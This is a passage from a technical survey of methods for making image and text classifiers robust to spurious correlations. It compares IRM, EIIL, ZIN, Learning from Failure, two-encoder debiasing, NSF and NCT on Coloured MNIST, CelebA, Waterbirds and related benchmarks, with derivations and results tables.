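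Experiments agree with the calculation. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) reports results for ordinary training with a penalty on the entropy of the representation, a method closely related to the bottleneck. On Coloured MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy only from 17.2% to 17.7%. On a ten-class version, where the target is the digit itself and shape therefore predicts it better than colour does, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.8%. The paper's theory assumes that the real feature varies less within a class than the spurious one. Coloured MNIST violates this assumption, because knowing the target leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about shape and only 0.610 bits about colour.

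### Four methods on both datasets

Lin and colleagues trained networks on images from both processes and tested them on images where the spurious feature matches the target only 10% of the time. They gave IRM the true environments. They gave none to EIIL, which infers them, or to "Learning from failure", which puts extra weight on examples that a first, biased network gets wrong. The last row shows ordinary training on the real feature alone.

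| Method | Environments given | Coloured MNIST (colour spurious) | MCOLOR (shape spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Real feature only | – | 72.1% | 85.0% |

A classifier that used only colour would score 10% on the first test and 85% on the second, while one that used only shape would score 75% and 10%. Ordinary training and learning from failure score close to the colour classifier, and EIIL scores close to the shape classifier. All three methods do well on one dataset and worse than random guessing on the other.

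EIIL comes from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, and its steps explain why it chooses shape both times.

1. Train an ordinary network, called the reference model. On these data it relies mainly on colour.
2. Freeze it, and divide the training images into two groups so that its outputs relate to the target as differently as possible in the two.
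3. Train a new network with an invariant learning method such as IRM, treating the groups as environments.

For a reference model that uses only colour, the most extreme division puts the images whose colour matches the target in one group and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in the first group and never in the second, while shape is right 75% of the time in both (63.75/85 and 11.25/15). The new network therefore learns to rely on shape. These figures all come from the pooled data, so the result is the same for MCOLOR, where colour is the real feature and the network learns to ignore it.

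Creager and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their guarantee requires either prior knowledge of the spurious feature or a reference model that extracts it, and they note that ordinary training on Coloured MNIST produces such a model. When it does, inferred environments can work better than the original ones, because colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one and 0% in the other, which exposes colour far more clearly than the original 80% and 90%. Creager and colleagues report higher accuracy with inferred environments on Coloured MNIST, but in Lin and colleagues' experiment EIIL outperformed IRM by only 0.8 points, well within EIIL's variation between runs.

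### The impossibility theorem

Lin and colleagues' theorem extends the example to any pooled dataset of inputs and targets. Let v be the invariant features, which they define as the direct causes of the target, and s the spurious ones. There is always another process that generates the same data and counts at least one of the spurious features among its invariant ones. With one feature of each kind, the reason is that the chain rule of probability works in any order:

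p(v,s,y) = p(v) · p(y|v) · p(s|v,y) = p(s) · p(y|s) · p(v|s,y)

The first product describes a process that starts with v, which helps determine y, and then generates s. The second describes a process that starts with s. Lin and colleagues show that the second process is always possible by constructing it. They draw s, convert random noise into a target y with the right probabilities given s, and then draw v from its distribution given s and y. This reproduces the joint distribution of the original data, whatever that distribution is.

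A method without annotations can do well on Coloured MNIST, as EIIL does, but whatever lets it succeed there will mislead it on a twin dataset with the same pooled data. The theorem does not imply that the two processes are equally likely. Someone who knows that the task is to read digits can dismiss the process behind MCOLOR, and a bias towards shape may be right for most photographs. Such a bias is still knowledge from outside the training examples, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state it explicitly.

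The same ambiguity exists in principle for rotated digits, because the training data do not rule out a later change in the link between shape and target. UAI and DSF resolve this ambiguity by treating every predictive feature as wanted.

### Environments in place of annotations

The theorem concerns data pooled without a record of where each example came from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, uses that record. It needs a label for each image's environment, but not for the digit's colour. IRM searches for a representation on which the same last layer is optimal in every environment.

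Searching for such a representation directly is difficult, because every candidate requires finding the best last layer for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, f is the network's output, and w is a number that scales it. If rescaling the output would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the network pays a penalty.

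Suppose a network for Coloured MNIST uses only colour. Its best output over the pooled data is the natural logarithm of the odds, ±1.73. This is too confident in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time, so the best w there is 0.80. It is not confident enough where colour is right 90% of the time, so the best w there is 1.27. A network that uses only shape outputs ±1.10, and its best w is 1 in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

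The penalty on colour is small, however. The squared slope is about 0.0075 in each environment, while using colour instead of shape lowers the loss by about 0.14. Using shape therefore gives a lower value of the objective than using colour only if λ is above about 19. With a suitable λ, Arjovsky and colleagues' network reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, against 17.1% for ordinary training.

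If the environment were its nuisance annotation, CAI would remove all information about the environment from z. This requirement differs from IRM's and doesn't help here. Red and green are equally common in both training environments, so colour alone carries no information about the environment. When z encodes colour, the probability of each label given z, p(y|z), changes between environments, and IRM's penalty responds to that change.

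### Objections to IRM

IRM can fail when there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study data with a fixed set of invariant features and dₑ nuisance features whose average values, for a given target, change with the environment. The features follow normal distributions, and the network receives a linear mixture of them. With unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than dₑ environments, but with dₑ or fewer, the best solution to its objective uses the nuisance features.

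Nuisances can pass IRM's test when combined. Suppose that colour and texture shift with the target by 2 and 1 units respectively in one environment and by 1 and 2 in the other, with equal noise throughout. Each feature's shift differs between environments, but their sum shifts by 3 in both. The same last layer is therefore best for the sum in both environments, so IRM does not rule it out. A predictor that relies on the sum will fail in a new environment where both shifts are reversed. Coloured MNIST has one nuisance and two training environments, which is enough to meet the threshold, but a photograph may have hundreds of nuisances.

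For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant but isn't. It uses only the real features on inputs whose nuisance values resemble those seen in training, and switches to all features elsewhere. With many nuisance dimensions, almost no training inputs trigger the switch, so the penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all inputs trigger it, and the predictor behaves like one trained in the ordinary way, getting almost every answer wrong if the correlations are reversed. This proves that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find one, and on Coloured MNIST the network evidently found something better.

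The practical penalty is also weaker than the idea behind it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses a two-feature problem like the coloured digits, but with the real feature right 90% of the time and the spurious one right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. Although the real feature is the better predictor, the optimal solution under the practical penalty relies on the spurious feature even more than ordinary training does. Adding more environments does not change the solution as long as the spurious feature is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. Any two distinct environments in these problems contain enough information to identify the invariant predictors, so the failure comes from the penalty.

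Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, raised a more practical objection. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections, each divided into environments. Under any one rule for choosing settings such as λ, no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point. For Coloured MNIST they held out each of the three environments in turn for testing, and the average depended heavily on the data used for choosing the settings:

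| Data used for choosing settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment, held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only when the researcher can use the test environment to choose settings. The calculation of λ above suggests why. Colour is the better predictor in the original training environments, so choosing λ for the highest accuracy there gives a value too small to remove colour. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* reports the same failure. With settings chosen on the training environments, IRM scored 16.5% on the original Coloured MNIST test, and versions with added entropy penalties scored 17.5% and 18.4%.

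The comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also supports the point about removing the environment from z. When settings were chosen on the test environment, the adversarial method DANN scored 58.3%, no better than ordinary training. A version that matches representations separately for each target value scored 62.0%.

Most of the seven collections contain changes of style, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects, rather than a reversed correlation. The general result is therefore weaker evidence about spurious correlations than the Coloured MNIST figures, which show that IRM needs more than a record of environments to succeed. Someone must also know enough about future data to choose λ, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method specify how to make such choices.

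### Auxiliary variables

Many datasets aren't divided into environments but do include other records, such as the date and place of each photograph. Lin and colleagues designed their own method, ZIN, to use such an auxiliary variable, Z. A small network assigns each example to one of K environments using only Z. ZIN fits a separate last layer for each environment, and the penalty is how much these layers outperform a shared one. The assignment network is trained to maximise the penalty, while the representation and the shared layer are trained to reduce both the penalty and the prediction error.

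Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN selects exactly the invariant features under two main conditions, along with some technical assumptions. Write g(Z) for any assignment of examples to environments:

- For the invariant features v, H(y|v,g(Z)) = H(y|v) for every g. Once v is known, no grouping based on Z may add anything about the target.
- For each spurious feature s, H(y|s) − H(y|s,g(Z)) is above zero for at least one g. Some grouping must show that the feature's relation to the target changes.

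Suppose the two environments of Coloured MNIST date from different years and Z is the year. Knowing the year leaves the uncertainty about the target given the shape at 0.811 bits, but lowers the uncertainty given the colour from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. In MCOLOR, knowing the year leaves the uncertainty given the colour unchanged, but lowers the uncertainty given the shape from 0.811 to 0.802 bits. Both conditions hold for both datasets, so ZIN should choose the right feature in each. The evidence amounts to 0.014 bits per image in Coloured MNIST and 0.010 in MCOLOR, so a small sample could easily hide it.

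The conditions are also necessary. ZIN drops an invariant feature if Z contains information about the target that the invariant features lack, so Z must not be a direct cause or effect of the target. ZIN also keeps a spurious feature if Z never reveals that the feature is unstable. Assigning each image freely to a group, as EIIL does, breaks the first condition too, because the assignment can depend on the target. If one group held all the images with target 1 and the other held all those with target 0, every feature would appear unstable, including the invariant one.

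Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to predict whether a person was smiling, which was correlated with gender in the training set. They gave ZIN other attributes as Z, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses, but not gender. The table shows accuracy in the worst test environment.

| Method | Outside information | Worst accuracy |
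|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 47.6% |
| EIIL | none | 50.5% |
| ZIN | one attribute | 47.6% |
| ZIN | four attributes | 63.5% |
| ZIN | seven attributes | 67.3% |
| IRM | environments based on gender | 75.0% |

The attributes recover much of what the gender annotations provide, although one of the seven is high cheekbones, which smiling may affect. If it does, the first condition may not hold. The effect of a poor choice of Z is clearer in satellite data. When models had to recognise types of land cover, with Africa as the test region, ordinary training scored 58.3%. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, and Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to the information that climate holds about land cover. EIIL, which uses no Z, scored 64.8%.

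With ZIN, the user therefore does not need to record the nuisance or even know what it is, but must know enough about cause and effect to rule out a direct link between Z and the target. The proofs cover selecting among given features and learning linear combinations of them, but not the nonlinear networks used in the image experiments.

### Pairs in which only the nuisance changes

A more direct way to supply the missing information is to show the network two versions of each input that differ only in the nuisance. For Coloured MNIST, the second version could be the same digit in the other colour. If the network must give both versions the same representation z, then z cannot encode the colour, however well colour predicts the target, but it can still encode the shape, which both versions share.

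A network could also satisfy this requirement by giving every image the same representation, so training must reward it for keeping what the two versions share. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, this kind of training recovers the shared part, called content, up to an invertible recoding. The proof allows content and style to be statistically dependent, the case in which the bottleneck fails.

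The choice of pairs specifies which feature is the nuisance. In MCOLOR, colour is the real feature, so recolouring the digits would remove it, and the right pair would be two different digits in the same colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make a similar point about augmentation, the routine practice of training on altered copies of images. They describe it as feature removal, which helps against a spurious correlation only if the practitioner happens to choose alterations that cancel it. Some alterations are also harder to make than others. Recolouring a digit takes one line of code, but changing the ground under a cow without changing the cow requires knowing which pixels belong to the cow.

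### How different the environments must be

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study how much data is needed to find the invariant features once environments are available. They measure the diversity of the environments by γ, which is roughly the most that a spurious feature's average value changes between environments when the invariant features are held fixed. If the target affects the spurious features in the same way in every environment, even unlimited data is not enough to identify the invariant features.

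For linear data with normal distributions, Zhou and colleagues derive the number of examples per environment at which recovery becomes possible:

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the input, k the number of invariant ones, and E the number of environments. Doubling E halves the examples needed in each environment, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. For Coloured MNIST, Zhou and colleagues use the difference between the environments' rates of wrong colours as a stand-in for γ. That difference is 0.1 in the original dataset. If the formula carried over to images, raising it to 0.4 would reduce the data needed by a factor of 16.

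The number of environments also matters because the formula assumes that they differ in every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 of them. This is the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found, since d − k is the number of nuisance dimensions. Fewer can be enough when the nuisances have a simpler structure, as with a single colour.

In simulations with 4 invariant features among 20, the share of invariant features correctly selected rose from 20%, the rate expected by chance, to 100% as γ was raised from 0.1 to 0.6. The evidence from images is less direct, because the "high diversity" version of Waterbirds had no shared bias between bird and background, which made the training data easier for every method. Greater diversity raised IRM's worst-group accuracy from 74% to 86%, but it also raised that of ordinary training from 68% to 84%.

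Zhou and colleagues also prove that finding an invariant direction can take too much computation to be practical, even with enough data. They construct problems with one invariant direction, which exhaustive search can find from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The search takes exponential time, however. Choosing 4 features among 20 gives 4,845 sets to try, while choosing 40 among 200 gives about 10⁴². They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can come close to the invariant direction on these problems, even with two very different environments. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

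This result depends on an unproved assumption about a simpler task, in which the target depends on a hidden combination of a few features among many. Zhou and colleagues assume that, for some versions of this task, a computer can generate examples quickly and an exhaustive search can find the combination from a moderate number of them, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find it reliably. They then add a spurious feature whose relation to the target differs between environments. Any fast method that found the invariant direction in the new problem would also solve the simpler task.

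Zhou and colleagues believe the assumption because of the planted clique problem, in which one must find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this when the group is small enough, but Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from that belief. Their result also concerns the worst case, and fast methods can work in easier cases, such as when each spurious feature's correlation with the target visibly changes between environments while each invariant feature's correlation stays constant. In the original Coloured MNIST, shape has a correlation of 0.5 with the target in both training environments, while colour has a correlation of 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. Zhou and colleagues place Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds approximately among these easier cases, so computational hardness is unlikely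 to explain why IRM fails on them.

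## Two encoders and the assumption that the nuisance is learned first

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, separate real features from spurious ones using the order in which a network learns them, without nuisance annotations. They assume that the nuisance is easier to learn than the real feature, so a network learns it first. They push one encoder towards the easy feature and another away from it, then recombine the encoders' outputs into examples that break the spurious correlation.

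### Learning from Failure

The assumption comes from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020). Nam and colleagues made their own version of Coloured MNIST, in which the target is the digit, no targets are flipped, and each digit has its own colour in 99% of the training images. They also used Corrupted CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in which each kind of object usually comes with one kind of damage, such as fog or pixelation. Images that follow the correlation are called aligned, and the exceptions are called conflicting. They trained ordinary networks on both datasets, then swapped target and nuisance and trained again. The table gives accuracy on test images in which target and nuisance are unrelated.

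| Target | Nuisance | Trained with the correlation | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.34% | 96.41% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Damage | 22.72% | 80.00% |
| Damage | Object | 98.34% | 99.62% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions but does serious harm in only one. Nam and colleagues conclude that a nuisance hurts only when it is easier to learn than the target. In the harmful cases, the loss on aligned images fell quickly to zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose before falling.

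Their method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks at once. The biased network is meant to learn only the nuisance, so it uses a loss that favours whatever it already gets right. If p is the probability it gives to the right class, this generalised cross-entropy is

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q, with q = 0.7

The GCE gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score of an image's class has magnitude 0.1 when p = 0.9 and 0.99 when p = 0.01. Under GCE the magnitudes are 0.093 and 0.039, so the easier image, with p = 0.9, now has more influence than the harder one.

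The other network trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but each image's loss is multiplied by a relative-difficulty weight:

W = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_other)

Suppose there are 99 green sevens for every red one. For a green seven, the biased network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the other network gives it 0.80. The losses are 0.010 and 0.223, so the weight W is 0.04. For a red seven, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.60, the losses are 3.00 and 0.51, and W is 0.85. Each red seven gets about 20 times the weight of a green one, which raises the red sevens' share of the total weight from 1% to about 17%.

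The method depends on how biased the first network is. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy, it also learned some of the digits' shapes, and the second network's accuracy was 49.90%, no better than ordinary training. When they used GCE instead, the second network's accuracy was 74.01%. On CelebA, with hair colour as the target and gender as the nuisance, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on conflicting faces from 52.52% to 81.24%. Group DRO, which uses nuisance annotations to minimise the loss of the worst group, reached 83.40%.

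Nam and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still know whether the nuisance is the easier feature to learn, and call this "a yes/no type of knowledge". They also assume that the training set contains some conflicting examples.

### Two encoders and swapped nuisances

Giving conflicting images more weight does not make them more varied. At a 1% share, Coloured MNIST has 491 conflicting images, and a network can memorise them. Lee and colleagues, using the annotations for this test only, found that variety helped more than weight. Accuracy was 67.19% when half of every training batch was conflicting but came from those 491 images, and 77.97% when only 1% of each batch was conflicting but came from a pool of 2,449 images.

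The aligned images vary widely in shape but always have the usual colour. Lee and colleagues therefore try to combine one image's shape with another's colour inside the network.

1. Two encoders read the same image. One computes z_p and the other z_n.
2. Two linear classifiers, C_p and C_n, each predict the target from both parts together.
3. C_n and the z_n encoder train with GCE, so they play the part of the biased network. C_p and the z_p encoder train with cross-entropy multiplied by W.
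4. The gradient from C_p's loss does not reach the z_n encoder, and the gradient from C_n's loss does not reach the z_p encoder.

This gives the loss

L_dis = W · CE(C_p(z_p, z_n), y) + λ₁ · GCE(C_n(z_p, z_n), y)

After 10,000 training steps, the method also shuffles the z_n vectors within each batch. Write z̃_n for the vector an image receives and ỹ for the target of the image it came from. The swapped examples add

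L_swap = W · CE(C_p(z_p, z̃_n), y) + λ₂ · GCE(C_n(z_p, z̃_n), ỹ)

and the full loss is L_dis + λ₃ L_swap. If a green seven receives the z_n of a blue three, C_p must still answer "seven" and C_n must answer "three". With ten equally common digits, about nine swaps in ten join a digit to another digit's usual colour, so nearly every swapped example is a conflicting one.

Swapping starts late in training because it only makes sense once the parts are separate. If z_n still contains some of the three's shape, the swapped example is partly a three but is labeled "seven", which adds label noise.

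In UAI and DSF, the predictor never receives z_n. Here C_p receives z_n even after training, and swapping trains C_p not to rely on it. This mostly worked on Coloured MNIST, where giving C_p another image's z_n lowered its accuracy only from 76.08% to 71.40%.

### Accuracy by share of conflicting examples

Lee and colleagues varied the share of conflicting images in Coloured MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. They also built a face dataset in which the target is age (young or old) and the nuisance is gender. Most of the women are young and most of the men are old, with 96 exceptions among 19,200 training images. The face test contains only conflicting images, so a network that relied on gender would score close to zero. ReBias, included for comparison, is designed for nuisances such as colour and texture that are visible in small patches of an image.

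| Dataset | Conflicting share | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | ReBias | Two encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.5% | 35.19% | 52.50% | 70.47% | 65.22% |
| | 1% | 52.09% | 61.89% | 87.40% | 81.73% |
| | 2% | 65.86% | 71.03% | 92.91% | 84.79% |
| | 5% | 82.17% | 80.57% | 96.96% | 89.66% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.08% | 28.57% | 22.27% | 29.95% |
| | 1% | 25.82% | 33.07% | 25.72% | 36.49% |
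| | 2% | 30.06% | 39.91% | 31.66% | 41.78% |
| | 5% | 39.42% | 50.27% | 43.43% | 51.13% |
| Faces | 0.5% | 56.87% | 62.20% | 59.46% | 63.87% |

Knowing what kind of nuisance is present helps more than knowing only that it is easy to learn, provided the knowledge is correct. ReBias, which relies on this knowledge, performs best on coloured digits at every share, but it is barely better than ordinary training on damaged photographs.

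The two encoders beat Learning from Failure by a wide margin on digits and by one to three points elsewhere. Even the margin on digits is uncertain, because Nam and colleagues reported 74.01% for Learning from Failure at the 1% share on their own version of the dataset, 12 points more than it scored in this comparison.

Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from:

| Version | Coloured MNIST, 1% | Faces, 0.5% |
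|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.09% | 56.87% |
| Two encoders, no swapping | 74.03% | 59.40% |
| Swapping from the start | 72.29% | 61.27% |
| Swapping after 10,000 steps | 81.73% | 63.87% |

On digits, the two encoders alone account for about three-quarters of the gain. Lee and colleagues' claim that early swapping makes performance worse holds only on digits, where the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Late swapping is clearly better on digits. The same comparison on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is hard to use because the full method scores 52.31% in it but 36.49% in the main results for the same share.

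The evidence of separation is also weaker on faces. C_n should identify gender in the face images, but it was right for only 49.00% of the test set, no better than guessing, whereas it identified the colour in Coloured MNIST 98.07% of the time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation remains difficult for attributes as complex as age and gender. The small gain on faces may therefore come mostly from something other than separating the nuisance into z_n.

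### Evidence that networks prefer the simple feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, precisely tested the preference for easy features. They call a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes using that feature. One of their datasets places a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, so either half identifies the class perfectly. After training, the network could no longer tell the classes apart when the digits were replaced at random, but it did as well as before when the photographs were, so it had ignored the photographs entirely.

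In their synthetic data, networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when it could reach only 95% accuracy and each complex feature could reach 100%. Combining several trained networks did not help.

The preference also appears in medical images. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes networks trained on X-rays in which pneumonia was correlated with the source of the data. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned the source, while one trained to identify the source showed almost no sign of learning about pneumonia.

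Simplicity explains what a network learns early, but not why further training fails to correct it. In the linear example described earlier, the trained model relies on the shortcut even though another input always equals the target. Puli and colleagues trace this to margins. If the targets are +1 and −1, an example's margin is the model's output times the target, so a positive margin means the prediction is correct. When a linear model can fit every training example, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

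A simplified case shows why a network favors the shortcut over the real input. Suppose the real input is ±1, the shortcut is ±10, there are 300 noise inputs, and the shortcut predicts the wrong label for only one training example.

- Using the real input alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1.
- Using the shortcut takes a weight of 0.1, which costs 0.01. The exception then has a margin of −1. Small weights on the 300 noise inputs, chosen to fit that one example, can raise its margin to 1 at a cost of about 4/300, or 0.013.

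The weights on the shortcut and the noise together give a penalty of about 0.02. The noise weights also shift the other margins a little, but doubling every weight would make up for this and keep the penalty below 0.1. The model has memorised the exception using noise that is useless on new data. Puli and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with more exceptions, as long as they are few compared with the number of noise inputs and the shortcut is large enough.

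To fix this, they use losses that penalise overly large margins, for example by adding λ log(1 + f²), where f is the model's output. This favours the real feature, which can give every example the same margin, over a shortcut, which gives a different margin to the examples where it fails. The method no longer relies on the assumption about learning order, but it does assume that the real feature determines the target without error. Hair colour in CelebA satisfies this assumption, but digit shape in Arjovsky and colleagues' Coloured MNIST does not, because some of the targets are flipped.

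### When the nuisance is not learned first

How much easier must the nuisance be? Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for a simplified model of network training. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and real features, and α the share of aligned examples. The spurious feature dominates early training if

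β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

For the network to learn the background first, the background only has to be 1.11 times as strong as the bird when 95% of examples are aligned, as in Waterbirds, but twice as strong when 75% are aligned. A weaker correlation can still mislead a network that doesn't learn it first.

A network can also learn the two features at the same time. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built data from "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one step at a time. The spurious staircase had 7 steps and the real one 14, and they agreed on 90% of examples. The network learned both at once. A biased network trained on such data contains part of the real feature, so its errors no longer identify the examples where the two features disagree. Qiu and colleagues constructed a case in which methods that rely on early shortcut learning fail completely.

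Even a slight impurity is costly, because aligned examples are so numerous. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate the share of conflicting examples among a biased network's errors. Let ρ be the aligned share and ε the rate at which the network's answer departs from the nuisance:

share = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, 72% of the errors are conflicting examples. If ε rises to 0.20, the share falls to 17%, and a method that emphasises the errors mostly emphasises ordinary examples that happened to be hard.

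The method can do worse than ordinary training when the real feature is easier to learn than the nuisance, as Learning from Failure did on MCOLOR.

### Annotations hidden in the validation set

Many methods described as free of annotations still use them to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Qiu and colleagues note that almost all methods for unknown nuisances assume a balanced validation set for extensive tuning. Puli and colleagues measured how much the annotations help by tuning each method twice, once for worst-group accuracy on annotated validation data and once for accuracy averaged over the classes, which requires only the targets.

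Two of the compared methods start with an ordinary network. Just Train Twice (JTT) retrains with extra weight on the examples that the first network got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) uses the first network's predictions to guess each example's group, then pulls together the representations of examples with the same target but different guessed groups. The last row shows the logarithmic margin penalty. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the nuisance is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, first with annotated validation data and then without it.

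| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% → 57.5% | 70.8% → 69.1% | 60.1% → 60.7% |
| JTT | 75.2% → 53.3% | 71.7% → 71.7% | 69.9% → 53.4% |
| CnC | 81.1% → 67.8% | 68.0% → 60.0% | 68.8% → 61.4% |
| Margin penalty | 82.8% → 74.2% | 78.2% → 77.9% | 68.4% → 66.8% |

When tuned without annotations, JTT does worse than ordinary training on CelebA and CivilComments. Tuning with annotations improves even ordinary training by 15 points on CelebA, so much of a method's apparent effect can come from its validation data. Each result is an average of only two runs, but JTT's drops are far larger than the variation between runs.

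The Waterbirds validation set also provides information about the nuisance. Garg and colleagues note that it is balanced across the four combinations of bird and background. Building such a set requires knowing the nuisance. A network that relies on the background loses accuracy on this set, so choosing the most accurate network selects against the shortcut even without annotations. This is probably why most of the Waterbirds figures change so little.

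*Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) treats the case where annotations are unavailable for training, model selection or tuning as separate and harder.

### Annotation-free methods of 2025 and 2026

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) introduces NSF, a method that looks for the nuisance in how a trained network arranges its representations. If most stars are purple and colour dominates the representation, a purple circle lies closer to the average star than to the average circle. NSF uses such misplaced examples in four steps.

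1. Average the representations of each class, and split the class into examples nearest their own average and examples nearest another class's average.
2. Average the two groups separately, then take the midpoint. This gives the large and the small group equal say, which cancels the nuisance.
3. Learn a scaling and a shift for each number in the representation that bring the examples of a class close to its midpoint. Numbers that record the nuisance shrink.
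4. Retrain the classifier on equal samples from the two groups.

Li and colleagues prove that the split is correct in a linear model if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, where B is the size of the spurious feature relative to the real one. This condition has the same form as Fazla and Hashemi's, but it concerns the finished representation rather than the order of learning. Li and colleagues say the method is limited when correlations are weaker.

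The neural classification tree (NCT), a June 2026 method by Garg and colleagues, turns the biased network's errors into new classes. After one to three passes through the data, NCT labels the landbirds that the network classified correctly "easy landbirds" and the rest "hard landbirds", and it splits the waterbirds the same way. The network then learns to predict these finer classes, and the split can be repeated. On Waterbirds, the "hard landbird" class contained 82.2% of the landbirds on water. A user can therefore see which hidden group the network assigns an image to.

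The table gives worst-group accuracy. On CelebA the worst group is usually blond men, who make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

| Method | Annotated training data | Annotated validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Li and colleagues) | no | no | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| NSF | no | no | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary training (Garg and colleagues) | no | no | 63.3% | 40.3% |
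| NCT | no | no | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Group DRO (Garg and colleagues) | yes | yes | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Neither new method used annotated validation data to choose its model. Li and colleagues used the network from the last training epoch, but they fit the transformation in step 3 on the validation set, which in Waterbirds is free of the spurious correlation. Garg and colleagues chose settings and depth by a pseudo worst-group accuracy, the lowest validation accuracy among the groups the tree had found. On Waterbirds, this score also came from balanced images.

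CelebA is the better test for both, and on it they come within about five points of group DRO. Their improvement over ordinary training is harder to state, because ordinary training scores from 40.3% to 72.8% on CelebA across these papers, depending on tuning. Comparisons between annotation-free methods also need care, because Li and colleagues list JTT and CnC as using no validation annotations, while Garg and colleagues and Puli and colleagues list both as using them.

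NSF also improved results where the nuisance is less obvious. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO. On CivilComments, it rose from 57.1% to 79.5%, higher than group DRO's 69.9%.

NCT depends directly on the nuisance being learned first, an assumption that was only partly true for one of its datasets. The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with very few eights in the training data. Eights turned out to be easy, and ordinary training already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 93.7% for NCT. NCT's pseudo worst-group accuracy also tracked the true worst-group accuracy poorly during training, with a rank correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.92 on CelebA.

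## Chest X-rays with a known nuisance

A researcher who knows the nuisance in advance does not have to infer it from the order in which a network learns. For example, doctors know that pneumonia appears in the lungs and that the type of X-ray machine has nothing to do with the disease, even if the machine predicts the diagnosis in a dataset that combines two hospitals. Puli and colleagues developed Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD) for this situation in the 2021 paper that gave the example of cows and penguins. NuRD needs the value of the nuisance for each training image, but not for the images it later classifies. It first breaks the correlation between nuisance and target in the training data, then makes the representation independent of the nuisance.

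### The cost of removing a correlated nuisance

Puli and colleagues' version of Coloured MNIST, which contains only zeros and ones, shows the reason for this order most clearly. In training, 90% of the green images have the target 1 and 90% of the red images have the target 0, while the shape of the digit matches the target in 75% of images. The test set reverses the relationship between colour and target.

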